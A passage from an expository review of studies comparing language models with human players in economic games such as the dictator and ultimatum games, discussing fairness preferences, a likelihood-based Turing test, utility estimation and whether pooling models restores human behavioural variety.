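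## ChatGPT and 88,595 human players in the same games

MobLab is an online platform on which instructors run economic games with their classes. *A Turing Test* (Mei, Xie and colleagues, 2023) used its records to compare two versions of ChatGPT with 88,595 people who had played the same games from the same instructions. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published the study in 2024, but the models date from March 2023. GPT-4 split the money equally in every dictator game, yet on average it did better than a randomly chosen person on a test of how human its choices look. These results are compatible because of how the test works.

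### Classrooms and chat sessions

The MobLab records cover 15,236 sessions in 59 countries between 2015 and 2023, more than half of them in the United States. Most players were college or high school students, so they are not a sample of the general population. *Modeling Human Behavior with Type Vectors Using AI* (Jackson, Manning and colleagues, 2026), which analyzes a later extract of the same data, adds that many sessions involved no real payments. It cites a 2020 study of about 2,000 classroom experiments, which found that behavior on MobLab broadly agrees with behavior in laboratories. Walter Yuan, one of the four researchers on the ChatGPT study, runs MobLab, and two others, Qiaozhu Mei and Matthew Jackson, advise it and own shares in it.

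The chatbots were GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4. Mei and colleagues left the temperature at 1 and used the standard opening instruction that the model is a helpful assistant. They ran 30 separate sessions for most roles, 80 for one game and 90 for another. Nobody paid the chatbots, so their choices were hypothetical too.

The six games contain eight roles. On MobLab the dictator and the ultimatum proposer each divide $100, and the responder names the smallest offer they would accept. In the public goods game, four players have $20 each, and every dollar in the pot pays 50 cents to each of them. The other three games are new here:

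- In the trust game, an investor with $100 passes any part of it to a banker. The amount triples on the way, and the banker decides how much to send back.
- In the bomb risk game, a player opens as many of 100 boxes as they like and earns a point for each, but gets nothing if one of them contains the bomb.
- In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each cooperate or defect. They get $400 each if both cooperate and $300 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $700 and the other gets nothing.

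### Fifty dollars every time

In every session, GPT-4 gave exactly $50 as dictator or offered exactly $50 as ultimatum proposer. The table compares both models with people on choices that involve sharing. The human figures are from Jackson and colleagues, whose data include 10,335 dictators. Standard deviations are in brackets.

| Choice | People | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dictator's gift, of $100 | 25.7 (21.7) | 35.2 (13.5) | 50 every time |
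| Proposer's offer, of $100 | 44.1 (20.0) | 45.2 (12.1) | 50 every time |
| Responder's minimum, of $100 | 34.9 (20.3) | 32.5 (14.7) | mostly near 1 or 50 |
| Investor's transfer, of $100 | 42.0 (36.1) | 36.3 (12.7) | mostly 50, never more |
| Banker's return, of $150 | 59.4 (39.5) | 112.5 (27.5) | usually 100, often 75 |
| Contribution to the pot, of $20 | 8.9 (5.8) | usually 10 | usually 10 |

As proposer, GPT-3.5 made offers that averaged within about a dollar of the human mean but varied less, with a standard deviation only 60% as large.

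Mei and colleagues found that human choices usually had several peaks, while the chatbots reproduced only some of them. The most obvious gap was at zero. Many people gave nothing as dictator, returned nothing as banker or contributed nothing to the pot, but neither chatbot ever did. If a model gave nothing as often as the dictators in Engel's meta-analysis, 36% of the time, the chance of never seeing it in 30 sessions would be about 1.5 in a million, so bad luck does not explain the gap. But a model that gave nothing 5% of the time would still have about a 21% chance of never doing so in 30 sessions, so the results can't rule out that a model occasionally gives nothing.

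GPT-4's equal split is better evidence of generosity in the dictator game than in the ultimatum game, because the recipient in the dictator game cannot reject the offer. Mei and colleagues calculate that GPT-4 would have earned $45.98 on average as an ultimatum game proposer against human responders, compared with $33.51 for human proposers. A proposer who cared only about money could hardly have earned more. GPT-3.5, like people, offered more as proposer than it gave as dictator, whereas GPT-4 split the money equally in both roles.

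Both chatbots were also more generous or cooperative than people in other games. In the first round of the prisoner's dilemma, 45% of people cooperated, while GPT-3.5 cooperated in 77% of its sessions and GPT-4 in 92%. The chatbots' answers to a standard 50-item personality test would not have predicted this. When Mei and colleagues gave them the test, GPT-4 scored higher for agreeableness than only 32% of people, and GPT-3.5 higher than only 17%. A researcher who wants to know how a model shares money therefore has to test it in a game that involves sharing money, rather than rely on its questionnaire answers.

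GPT-3.5's average gift rose from $35 to $46 when Mei and colleagues asked it to explain its choice, and to $42 when they mentioned a game host. As dictator, GPT-4 still gave $50 in both cases, and also when they told it to act as a mathematician, a journalist or an investment fund manager. This fits Horton and colleagues' suggestion that a prompt needs to state a motive, because a job title doesn't specify how such a person would share. Occupations did change GPT-4's decisions as a responder. As a mathematician it usually accepted $1, which maximizes earnings and is the textbook answer a mathematician might be expected to know. As a legislator it usually demanded $50.

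These models are old, but Jackson and colleagues report that GPT-4.1 with a default prompt also tends to stick to one or two choices per game.

### A Turing test based on likelihood

In Alan Turing's original test, an interrogator talks to a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Mei and colleagues replaced the conversation with a calculation. For each role, they repeated the following steps 10,000 times:

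1. Draw one action at random from the chatbot's sessions.
2. Draw one action at random from the human players.
3. Look up how common each of the two actions is among the human players.
4. Count a win for the chatbot if its action is the more common one, a loss if it is less common, and a tie if the two are equally common, which usually means that they are the same action.

Comparing people with other people as a benchmark gave about 39.5% wins, 21% ties and 39.5% losses on average over the eight roles. GPT-4 won 45.2% of its comparisons and lost 31.3%, so it passed by this measure. GPT-3.5 won 30.0% and lost 45.3%, so it failed.

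The test's weakness is that it rewards typical actions. Suppose 50% of people give $50, 30% give nothing and 20% give $20. A model that always gives $50 never loses. It ties half the time, when the human draw is also $50, and wins otherwise because $50 is the most common amount. The table compares this model with two other invented models, using the Wasserstein distance from section 1.

| Model | Wins | Ties | Losses | Wasserstein distance from people |
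|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives 50, 0 and 20 as often as people do | 31% | 38% | 31% | $0 |
| Always gives 50 | 50% | 50% | 0% | $21 |
| Always gives 20 | 0% | 20% | 80% | $21 |

The perfect copy of the population only draws, because its results are indistinguishable from those of people playing against people. The two constant models are equally far from the human distribution, but the one that repeats the most popular choice never loses, while the other never wins. Liang makes the general point that a model that always plays the most common human action gets the best possible result. A model can therefore pass even if its choices don't vary at all.

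The result was very similar in the ultimatum game. As proposer, GPT-4 always offered $50, and it won 66.1% of its comparisons, tied 33.9% and lost none. Since its offer never varied, we can infer from these figures that roughly a third of the people offered exactly half and that no other offer was more common.

The dictator game was less favorable to GPT-4, because half is not the most common human gift. GPT-4 won 45.6%, tied 20.6% and lost 33.9%. The ties suggest that about a fifth of human dictators gave exactly half. GPT-4 loses only when the human's choice is more common than giving half. Two choices that common would add up to more than 33.9%, so it must have lost to a single choice, almost certainly giving nothing. If so, about a third of MobLab's dictators gave nothing, which is close to Engel's 36%.

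As dictator, GPT-3.5 came closer than GPT-4 to both the human mean and standard deviation, but it lost 75.4% of its comparisons because it often gave amounts, such as $30, that few people choose. Anyone who used this test to pick a model for a silicon sample would have preferred GPT-4, which gave the same answer every time.

Mei and colleagues concede the point in a footnote. They observe that an AI which always plays the most common human action will always win or tie under their test, and they describe an alternative that it would fail. The interrogator would know the chatbot's distribution as well as the human one, and would use Bayes' rule to work out which of the two probably produced an action. In the example above, a $50 gift has probability 0.5 if it comes from a person and 1 if it comes from the model that always gives $50. With no other information, the interrogator should think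 that the model made it with probability

1 / (1 + 0.5) = 2/3

Every gift from that model would therefore be evidence that the giver was not human. The same would be true of a $50 gift from a person, and an interrogator who saw two $50 gifts could not tell which came from the model. A gift of nothing or of $20 could only have come from a person.

Mei and colleagues preferred their own version of the test because Turing's interrogator has no inside knowledge of the machine. That is a fair reason if the question is whether one choice could pass for a person's, but a poor one if the model is meant to replace human subjects, because a researcher can then run it as often as they like and learn its distribution of choices.

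*How Different AI Chatbots Behave?* (Xie, Liu et al., 2024), a follow-up by the same four researchers and several colleagues, tested five families of chatbots and compared the distributions of their choices directly with those of humans. The follow-up added this comparison because the Turing test cannot capture the full range of human behavior. No chatbot closely matched people, as measured by Wasserstein distance. The closest was a version of GPT-3.5, whose choices were relatively diverse.

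### One subject or a population

Mei and colleagues found that the chatbots' choices were narrower than the humans', but they caution that this difference is not informative in itself. Repeated runs of one chatbot show variation within a single subject, while the human data mostly show variation between people (see section 1). A single person might be just as repetitive if asked 30 times.

This defense of GPT-4 works for the dictator game. About a fifth of people seem to give exactly half, and someone who believes in equal shares would presumably do so every time. But the MobLab data can't be used to test the comparison, because they contain hardly any repeated choices by the same person in the same game.

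GPT-4's answers as a responder are harder to interpret as coming from a single subject, because they piled up near $1 and $50. In the Fehr-Schmidt formula, a responder offered x dollars out of 100 scores x − α(100 − 2x) by accepting and 0 by rejecting. Someone who accepts $1 must have an α of about 0.01 or less, while someone who rejects $49 must have an α above 24.5, so no one with stable preferences would give both answers. Either the subject is very inconsistent or different sessions produced different characters, and one answer per session is not enough to tell which.

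The caveat also does not help a researcher who treats repeated runs as a population. If 30 runs amount to one person answering 30 times, the silicon sample has only one subject. Liang separates two ways to read such runs. The model may be a single representative agent, in which case its answers could reveal typical behavior but little about how people differ. Or each answer may be a random draw from the human population, in which case the spread of answers should match the human spread, and Mei and colleagues' results show that it is far narrower. The narrow spread is a failure only under the second reading, but the runs are unsuitable for studying heterogeneity under either.

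Liang adds a third possibility, that the model is a collection of identities that a researcher can call up with suitable prompts. This is the assumption behind the names and personas in section 2. It concerns what the model can do with those prompts, so it gives no reason to expect that repeating a default prompt will produce a mixture of people.

Mei and colleagues also see a risk in the chatbots' narrow range of behavior. They warn that because one chatbot deals with a huge number of people, putting it in charge of many decisions could reduce the diversity of strategies in use. In a University of Michigan article about the study, Wadley describes the narrow range as a limitation in product design, policymaking and education, where the diversity of human preferences matters.

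### The weights that fit the choices

Mei and colleagues also asked what preferences would explain the choices. They began with a weighted average like Charness and Rabin's, except that a single weight, b, applies to a player's own payoff whether that player is ahead or behind:

U = b × own + (1 − b) × partner

A selfish player has b = 1, and a total-maximizing player has b = 0.5. For each value of b, they calculated the best expected score a player could get against a randomly drawn human partner, then measured how far each actual choice fell short:

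error(b) = average of (1 − U(choice) / U(best choice))²

The average error over the games was lowest at b = 0.5 for both chatbots and at b = 0.6 for people. Mei and colleagues conclude that the chatbots act as if they give equal weight to their own and their partner's payoffs. They describe people as more varied and harder to predict with any single weight.

The difference between 0.5 and 0.6 is small, and GPT-4's errors at those two values are the same to two decimal places. The linear formula also has a problem, which Mei and colleagues partly acknowledge. In three of the seven roles in the analysis, no behavior could have counted against b = 0.5. In the dictator game the total is always $100, so a player with b = 0.5 is indifferent between all possible gifts, and giving nothing, half or everything produces an error of exactly zero. The same is true of the banker, who also divides a fixed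 sum. It appears to be true of the public goods game as well, where each dollar contributed costs the contributor 50 cents and brings each other player 50 cents.

Nor can indifference explain why GPT-4 gave $50 every time. For that, Mei and colleagues' second formula is more useful:

U = (b × √own + (1 − b) × √partner)²

With b = 0.5, an equal split of $100 now scores 50 and keeping everything scores 25, so the formula favors equality. Fitting it to the dictator game with a model of noisy choice gives estimates for b of 0.500 for GPT-4, 0.582 for GPT-3.5 and 0.658 for people. The GPT-4 estimate fits every choice it made. A person who maximized the formula with b = 0.658 would give about $21, but the two most common human choices were to give nothing and to give half.

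## Estimates of how much weight models put on other people's payoffs

Mei and colleagues fitted a single weight to all of a chatbot's sessions. With enough decisions from each simulated subject, a researcher can instead fit a utility function to each subject separately and measure how much the estimates vary. Selfish and egalitarian subjects will differ in their parameters even if they give the same amount in one dictator game. The estimates also predict what each subject should do in games it has not played. This method requires choices that contain enough information to determine the parameters, and language models often don't produce such choices.

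### A hundred runs of GPT-3.5

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, took this approach with GPT-3.5-Turbo. In each run, the model divided 100 points between itself and an anonymous stranger 25 times, at exchange rates that changed from round to round. A point might be worth 80 cents if kept and 20 cents if given away. They did 100 runs at temperature 0, then did the same for choices between two risky assets, between money today and money in a month, and between meat and tomatoes. They also recruited 347 people from a representative US sample and gave each person one of three versions of the instructions.

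They first checked whether any utility function could explain a subject's choices, using the GARP test from section 1. Their consistency score is 1 if a subject never violates GARP. A score of 0.95 means that the violations disappear if we allow the subject to waste 5% of each budget. In the sharing task GPT-3.5 averaged 0.997 and people averaged 0.967. They then fitted the function

U = (b × own^r + (1 − b) × other^r)^(1/r)

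The weight on the subject's own payment is b, and r measures whether the subject cares more about the total or about equality (they write α and ρ). At b = 0.5, a subject with r = 1 sends every point to the person for whom it is worth more, while one with a very negative r makes the payoffs equal. Mei and colleagues' second formula is the case r = 0.5.

Pooling all runs gave a weight on the player's own payoff of 0.512 for GPT-3.5, compared with 0.735 for people. When a point is worth the same to both players, these weights and the fitted values of r imply that GPT-3.5 keeps about 52 of the 100 points and people keep about 82.

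The difference in spread is larger. When Chen and colleagues estimated b separately for each subject, the standard deviation was 0.203 among people and 0.019 among GPT-3.5's runs. Raising the temperature to 1 increased the model's standard deviation only to 0.025. None of eight demographic descriptions, such as "elderly" or "college education", raised it above 0.023.

Some of the human scatter is estimation error, because people choose less consistently than GPT-3.5 and each person's estimate rests on only 25 choices. But another check, which assumes no utility function, also indicates that people differed more than GPT-3.5's runs did. Much as Andreoni and Miller had done, the researchers built synthetic subjects by drawing each choice at random from different subjects. This raised the share violating GARP at least once from about 48% to 99.8% for people, but only from 19% to 26% for GPT-3.5.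 The model's runs were therefore nearly interchangeable, which is good evidence that the 100 simulated subjects were effectively one subject repeated.

It is less clear that b measures generosity, because the pooled estimates for all four tasks suggest another explanation. In the table, b is the weight on one's own payment in one task, and on the better outcome, money today and meat in the other three.

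| Task | GPT-3.5, b | GPT-3.5, r | People, b | People, r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self or stranger | 0.512 | 0.520 | 0.735 | 0.330 |
| Two risky assets | 0.508 | 0.488 | 0.618 | 0.335 |
| Today or in a month | 0.504 | 0.466 | 0.513 | 0.981 |
| Meat or tomatoes | 0.501 | 0.491 | 0.583 | 0.386 |

GPT-3.5's estimates are close to 0.5 everywhere. If b and r are both exactly 0.5, the best choice under the formula is to divide the points in proportion to what they are worth. So the model may simply have applied this arithmetic rule to both strangers and tomatoes. Its reply to one practice question fits the rule. When points were worth 80 cents kept and 20 cents passed, it said it would keep 80 and pass 20. The rule produces an even split when points are worth the same to both sides, but it is not egalitarian. If a point is worth twice as much to the stranger, someone following the rule keeps 33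 of 100 points, whereas someone seeking equal payoffs would keep 67.

GPT-3.5's consistency also depended on the wording. When Chen and colleagues stated prices as points per dollar instead of dollars per point, its average score in the sharing task fell to 0.698. When they offered a list of 11 options, it fell to 0.871. People's scores fell less in both versions. Chen and colleagues declined to estimate GPT-3.5's preferences under either wording because they doubted that its choices reflected any sensible utility function.

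### Ten models at the Federal Reserve

*What Do LLMs Want?* (Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026), a Federal Reserve working paper, tested ten newer models whose weights anyone can download. In its dictator game, player A offers player B a share of a pot. If B rejects the offer, A keeps the whole pot, so A has no selfish reason to offer anything. The researchers asked for about 120 offers per model and varied the size of the pot, whether the model had to give reasons, and the perspective. The model either advised player A, acted as player A in a game described in the third person, or played against "me" in the first person.

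The table gives approximate average offers from Cook and colleagues' regressions. The last column is the model's aversion to being ahead (β in section 1). They swap the letters α and β and report logarithms, which are converted back to ordinary values here.

| Model | Advising A | Acting as A | First person | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 | 53% | 54% | 51% | 3.7 |
| Phi 4 | 52% | 45% | 54% | 1.5 |
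| Mistral v0.3 | 44% | 49% | 49% | 1.8 |
| Phi 4 Reasoning Plus | 35% | 47% | 34% | 2.0 |
| Phi 4 Reasoning | 30% | 44% | 36% | 1.6 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 6% | 51% | 29% | 2.3 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 1% | 44% | 16% | 1.5 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1% | 45% | 46% | 2.6 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2% | 2% | 20% | 0.2 |
| Gemma 3 | 0% | 0% | 0% | none |

Cook and colleagues' plots show most models' offers concentrating near half, although averages don't show how many offers were exactly half. Several models have a second peak near zero. Much of this resemblance to the human pattern comes from whether the model is advising player A or playing the game itself. Llama 4 Scout offers almost nothing when it advises and nearly half when it plays, so its two peaks are not evidence of selfish and fair subjects.

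Cook and colleagues take their human benchmark from a meta-analysis by Nunnari and Pozzi, which puts the two aversion parameters at about 0.42 and 0.49. The estimates for all the fitted models except Maverick are far above both figures, so the comparison holds regardless of which figure measures aversion to being ahead. Cook and colleagues conclude that these models show stronger inequality aversion than people typically do.

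The direction of that result is more credible than its size. Fehr and Schmidt assumed that β is below 1, because anyone with a higher β would throw away their own money to be less far ahead. Estimates between 1.5 and 3.7 imply that nearly all these models would do this, but none of them was offered the choice.

Some models also seem to have misunderstood the game. Phi 4 justified one offer of 40% by saying that offers of 40–50% are commonly accepted. Acceptance matters in the ultimatum game, but in this game Phi 4 would have kept everything if B had rejected the offer. Gemma 3 made the same mistake when justifying a lower offer, saying it was betting that B would accept something rather than nothing.

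### Moving the peak

Cook and colleagues then tried to change the models' preferences in three ways. They first gave seven models the personas of 60 fictional people from a synthetic dataset that mimics the US population, and collected about 25,000 answers from each model. This let them separate differences between personas from variation in the answers of a single persona. The persona (together with its position in the prompt) explained about 65% of the variation in offers for Gemma 3, but only 1% to 6% for the other six models. In those six, two answers from the same persona differed about as much as answers from two different personas, so the spread of their answers is mostly noise. Gemma 3's personas did differ from each other, and those who had studied business, education or STEM subjects offered less.

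Their second method was to disguise the game. In one version, a currency trader can offer a buyer a discount on a position, and receives the full value if the buyer refuses. The trader's payoffs match the dictator's, but the prompt no longer describes two people dividing money. In this version, both Llama 4 models' answers went from clustering at one value to clustering at zero, and other models' answers generally moved toward zero too.

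Finally, they changed the models' activations, the numbers a network computes on the way to its answer. They ran a model on pairs of prompts that differed in only a few words, such as "rationally optimizing agent" and "fair and equitable agent", and took the difference in activations. Adding a multiple of this difference while the model played the dictator game moved its offers toward zero, and subtracting it moved them toward an even split. At extreme settings, even Gemma 3 made egalitarian offers.

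These interventions can change the model's usual answer, but they mostly just move the peak. Under the Fehr-Schmidt formula, the best gift jumps from nothing to half as β passes one half, so if steering amounts to changing β, most steering strengths will produce one peak or the other. At exactly one half, the dictator is indifferent between all gifts from nothing to half, so even slight noise would scatter the answers widely. But as with a higher temperature, every simulated subject would still have the same preferences. Varying the preferences themselves would require steering different subjects by different amounts, in proportions taken from human data, like Horton and colleagues' weights for their personas.

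### Separating preferences from mistakes

Suppose that dictators can only keep all $10 or split the money evenly. A dictator scores 10 − 10β by keeping everything and 5 by splitting, so under the choice rule from section 1 the probability of splitting is

P(split) = 1 / (1 + exp(−λ × (10β − 5)))

where a higher λ means more precise choices. Now take two pools of simulated subjects with an average β of 0.6. In the concentrated pool everyone has β = 0.6, and in the mixed pool half have β = 0.3 and half have β = 0.9.

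| Pool | λ | Share who split | Subjects who choose the same when asked twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concentrated | very high | 100% | 100% |
| Mixed | very high | 50% | 100% |
| Concentrated | 0.2 | 55% | 50% |
| Mixed | 1 | 55% | 88% |

When choices are precise, the average β predicts behavior poorly, because one pool always splits and the other splits only half the time. With the noise levels in the last two rows, the pools have the same average preference and the same histogram, although one contains two types and the other a single type choosing almost at random. We can distinguish them only by repeating the question.

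Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, a paper from October 2026, estimate preferences and errors together. Leaving out some details, their choice rule is

P(action) = (1 − ε) × exp(λ × value) / (sum of exp(λ × value) over all actions) + ε / (number of actions)

They write the precision λ as β. The lapse rate ε is the probability that the subject ignores the values and picks an action at random. With low precision, subjects mainly confuse options of nearly equal value, while a lapse can produce any choice. In the two-option game above, a committed egalitarian with a lapse rate of 10% would keep everything 5% of the time. A researcher who classified a sample of such egalitarians from one choice each would report that 5% of them were selfish.

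Random errors can also make models look as if they agree. In *The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models*, Seror (2025) estimated utility functions for 39 models from their answers to moral questions. Only seven models were more consistent than 95% of random choosers, and about two would be expected to reach that level by chance. Those seven models' ideal answers all fell between 2.2 and 3.06 on a scale from 0 to 5. This may reflect a shared moderate outlook, but near-random answers would plausibly average out near the middle too. Seror says the models' inconsistency limits what these estimates can show.

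### What the choices cannot determine

Joint estimation does not always solve the problem, because different combinations of preference and precision can predict the same choices. In the simplest case, which Abels and colleagues explain, doubling every weight in the utility function and halving λ leaves the predicted choices unchanged, because only the product of λ and utility enters the choice rule. They deal with this by requiring the sizes of their weights on money, equality and the environment to add up to 1.

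The Fehr-Schmidt formula avoids that particular problem by fixing the weight on one's own payoff at 1, but a related one remains in the dictator game. Each extra dollar given, up to half, changes the dictator's utility by 2β − 1, and each dollar beyond half lowers it by 1 + 2α. The probabilities of all possible gifts therefore depend on just two numbers:

λ × (2β − 1) and λ × (1 + 2α)

In Cook and colleagues' model as they write it, the choices can't determine all three unknowns, which are α, β and the precision. Their estimates for Phi 4 correspond to β = 1.48 and α = 1.82, but β = 0.99 and α = 0.66 with twice the precision predict exactly the same distribution of offers. The numbers in their table must therefore depend partly on something other than the offers, such as where the fitting procedure started. The sign of 2β − 1 is more reliable, because it follows from whether offers closer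 to half are more common than offers closer to nothing.

Varying the price of giving helps separate β from λ. If the recipient gets $2 for each dollar given, and the dictator is still ahead, each dollar given changes the dictator's utility by 3β − 1 instead of 2β − 1. A subject with β = 0.6 and λ = 10 and another with β = 0.9 and λ = 2.5 behave identically at the ordinary one-for-one price, because λ × (2β − 1) is 2 for both. At the new price, λ × (3β − 1) is 8 for the first and 4.25 for the second, so their choices differ. Chen and colleagues' 25 exchange rates are therefore much better for separating the two parameters than a single dictator game.

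These weights are harder to estimate when a model always makes the same choice. Gemma 3 offered nothing every time, and Cook and colleagues could not estimate its parameters. Any β below one half fits such data if the precision is high enough, just as any β above one half fits a model that always splits evenly. So the more uniform a sample's choices are, the less researchers can learn from them about the strength of the preference behind them. Bayesian methods like those of Abels and colleagues still return an estimate, but it depends heavily on the prior, the range of values that the researcher considered plausible beforehand. If the prior is the same for every subject, uninformative choices would produce similar estimates for all of them, which researchers could mistake for a lack of variation in preferences.

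Abels and colleagues reduced these problems by collecting far more varied data. They tested Gemma 4, Muse Glimmer and Qwen 3.8 in three games about shared resources, including a public goods game, each with a scripted partner whose rule the model knew. Each game had 500 scenarios with different payoffs, and the researchers repeated 100 of these ten times to measure how much the answers varied. Estimating preferences and errors together predicted choices in new scenarios better than assuming nearly error-free play. They caution that even this method doesn't uniquely separate preferences from errors.

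Their results also suggest that the weight a model puts on other people's payoffs may depend on the task. Without a persona, all three models valued their own and the other person's payoff about equally in a set of one-off choices, which included tasks from Andreoni and Miller and from Bruhin and colleagues. Mei and colleagues had also estimated equal weights for ChatGPT. In the three games, however, the weight on the partner's payoff was close to zero.

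Abels and colleagues found that the models' aversion to inequality was close to zero in both settings, whereas Cook and colleagues found strong aversion. The two studies tested different models, but the difference in tasks may also have contributed. Cook and colleagues' game has only a one-to-one exchange rate, at which a player who maximizes the total payoff can make the same choices as an egalitarian. Several of Abels and colleagues' one-off tasks can distinguish the two.

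Abels and colleagues also gave the models 23 personas with known target weights. In the games, the estimates were close to the targets at the extremes. Personas meant to put none of their concern for money on the partner's payoff had an average estimated share of 0.05, and those meant to put all of it there averaged 0.93. Intermediate targets were harder to tell apart. Personas meant to put a third of their total weight on money averaged 0.47, and those meant to put half on it averaged 0.48. The moderate types missing from Horton and colleagues' mixture may therefore be hard to create with instructions alone.

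## Whether pooling models, prompts and sampling settings restores the human spread

Gemma 3 offered nothing in every run of Cook and colleagues' dictator game, while OLMo 2 offered about half. If each model behaves like a single subject, the obvious way to get more spread is to use more models. A researcher could run the game on several models, vary the wording of the instructions and the temperature, and treat the pooled answers as a population. This needs no theory of social preferences and no personas, and it costs little more than running one model.

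On paper it can work perfectly. Call one model with one prompt and one set of sampling settings a component. The variance of an equal mixture then has two parts:

variance of the pool = average variance within components + variance of the components' averages

The studies so far suggest that answers from one model with a fixed prompt and sampling settings usually vary little, but that answers can differ a lot between such combinations. Pooling equal numbers of answers from a model that always gives 0 and a model that always gives 50 reproduces exactly the invented population from section 1, although neither model's answers vary. So whether pooling restores the human spread depends on whether real models differ from each other in the way people do, and on whether a combination that looks selfish in one game still looks selfish in the next.

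### What different models do with the same money

Araujo and Uhlig (2026), in *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, had six models propose how to split sums from $10 to $10,000 in the ultimatum game. The model either played for itself or advised a person, and the responder was either a person or another AI. They began with 100 runs of each prompt but cut this to 50 because the answers varied so little.

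They sort the offers into three modes: payoff-maximizing offers close to zero, human-like offers around half, and "altruistic" offers well above half. The standard deviations in the table are calculated from the reported standard errors. The last column shows the share of variance in a model's offers explained by the stake and the players' identities.

| Model | Average offer | Standard deviation over all prompts | Variance explained by the prompt |
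|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 8% | 12 points | 29% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23% | 25 points | 89% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B version) | 33% | 19 points | 94% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44% | 45 points | 85% |
| Mistral 7B | 62% | 21 points | 14% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 68% | 23 points | 84% |

The mean of these six averages is 39.7%, close to the human mean, which is typically slightly above 40%, but the offers are distributed differently. People most often offer exactly half, whereas in this pool one model's average offer of 8% offsets two averages above 60%.

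DeepSeek's spread is also misleading, because pooling its prompts makes differences between situations look like differences between people. Its standard deviation of 19 points nearly equals the 20 points among MobLab's human proposers, but the MobLab players all answered the same question, while DeepSeek answered sixteen different ones. When the stake and the players are held fixed, DeepSeek's standard deviation drops to about 5 points.

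The same model can also produce different modes under different prompts. The larger Llama offered roughly 90% of a $10 stake when it played for itself and roughly 20% when it advised a person. A researcher who pools both prompts therefore gets very generous and rather stingy subjects from one model, in proportions set by the choice of prompts rather than by how people behave.

Calling offers above half "altruistic" may also be wrong. Many of the models' stated reasons concern the risk of rejection. Mistral once recommended keeping $1 and giving away $9 to be sure of getting something. Araujo and Uhlig warn that such rationales are unreliable evidence of how a model reached its offer, but if this one is accurate, the offer reflects a badly misjudged strategy rather than concern for the other player.

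*Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games* (Polachek, Romano and Tonguc, 2026) compares ten models with villagers in northeast India who played the ultimatum game in an experiment published in 2011. The stakes ran from 20 to 20,000 rupees for the villagers and up to 200,000 for the models. The instructions said that the lowest possible offer would earn the proposer the most if the responder cared only about money, and the villagers offered just 19% of the stake on average. GPT-4o, GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Sonnet 4.5 offered more than the villagers at every stake, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro offered less at every stake, and the other four offered more at some stakes and less at others.

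The next table gives averages at 200 rupees, with standard deviations in brackets, again calculated from standard errors and accurate to about a point. Each model's figures combine runs in which it started with no money and runs in which it started with 493 rupees. Polachek and colleagues did not test human dictators. The table uses their model names, but their list of model identifiers shows that "GPT-5.1" was GPT-5 and "Opus 4.1" was Opus 4.5.

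| | Gift as dictator, % | Offer as ultimatum proposer, % |
|---|---|---|
| People | – | 17 (12) |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 21 (24) | 39 (21) |
| GPT-4 | 48 (7) | 18 (12) |
| GPT-4o | 46 (9) | 36 (12) |
| GPT-5.1 | 39 (21) | 44 (5) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 14 (2) | 1 (2) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 23 (10) | 35 (9) |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0 (0) | 3 (7) |
| Kimi K1.5 | 47 (12) | 0.5 (0) |
| Opus 4.1 | 10 (5) | 37 (9) |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 50 (0) | 40 (0) |

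An equal mixture of the ten proposers would have a standard deviation of about 19 points, compared with 12 among people, so pooling adds too much spread here. About three-quarters of the mixture's variance would come from differences between models. Only GPT-4's average is anywhere near the human average of 17%. Three models average 3% or less, and the other six average between 35% and 44%.

Some of the spread within models is also an artifact of pooling prompts. At 20,000 rupees, Sonnet 4.5 gives an average of 35% as dictator, with a standard deviation of about 15 points. It would produce the same figures if it always gave 20% at one level of starting wealth and 50% at the other.

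Polachek and colleagues also tried an ultimatum prompt that ended with a request to respond as a human would. This raised Kimi's offers by about 30 percentage points. The request can evidently also make a model's offers less varied, and so less like those of a group of humans. Sonnet 4.5 offered exactly 30% in all 1,500 runs with this prompt, and the standard deviation of Opus's offers, after allowing for stake and wealth, fell from about 15 points to about 3.

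Rewording the dictator game has mostly added generous answers. Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2025), in *Benevolent Dictators?*, gave eight models ten neutral phrasings of the game, ten times each, and separately varied the amount, the currency and the system prompt (the standing instructions a developer puts before the conversation). Most models centered on an equal split throughout, and DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 3 Haiku hardly moved from it. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Grok 3 mini were erratic, and Gemini gave away far more when the currency was "BTC" than when it was "Bitcoin".

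Einwiller and colleagues plot the spread but don't report figures for it. When models departed from the equal split, they tended to give away more than half, with Qwen 2.5 7B as the main exception. Human dictators who depart from it mostly give less than half, so pooling these prompts would fill the upper half of the scale, which people rarely use. Fear of rejection can't explain the models' gifts, unless they confused the dictator game with the ultimatum game, as some models did in Cook and colleagues' study.

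### How far apart the models are from each other

Models can also be so similar that pooling them achieves little. Xie and colleagues collected 50 runs per model in the six MobLab games in 2024 and measured the Wasserstein distance between every pair of models and between each model and people. For 17 model versions, the distance from people ranged from 17.2 to 27.4. Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large 2 come from different companies but were only 4.5 apart, so including both in a sample adds very little variety.

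These distances limit how closely a pool can match people. GPT-4o's distances to the five flagship models, counting zero for itself, average 10.6, so it is at most 10.6 from an equal mixture of the five. It is 24.0 from people. That distance can't exceed GPT-4o's distance to the mixture plus the mixture's distance to people, so the mixture must be at least 24.0 − 10.6 = 13.4 from people. The mixture could therefore be closer to people than the best single model, at 17.2, but it can't come close to matching them.

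Xie and colleagues also found that the smaller Llama 3 and Claude 3 models gave more varied answers than the larger ones, and that newer versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 had become less varied in most or several of the games. A pool chosen for variety would therefore favor small and outdated models, and variety alone is a questionable reason to use them as stand-ins for people. It is unclear how current models would fare, because these four comparisons used only models from 2025 or earlier.

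### Temperature and 360 specifications

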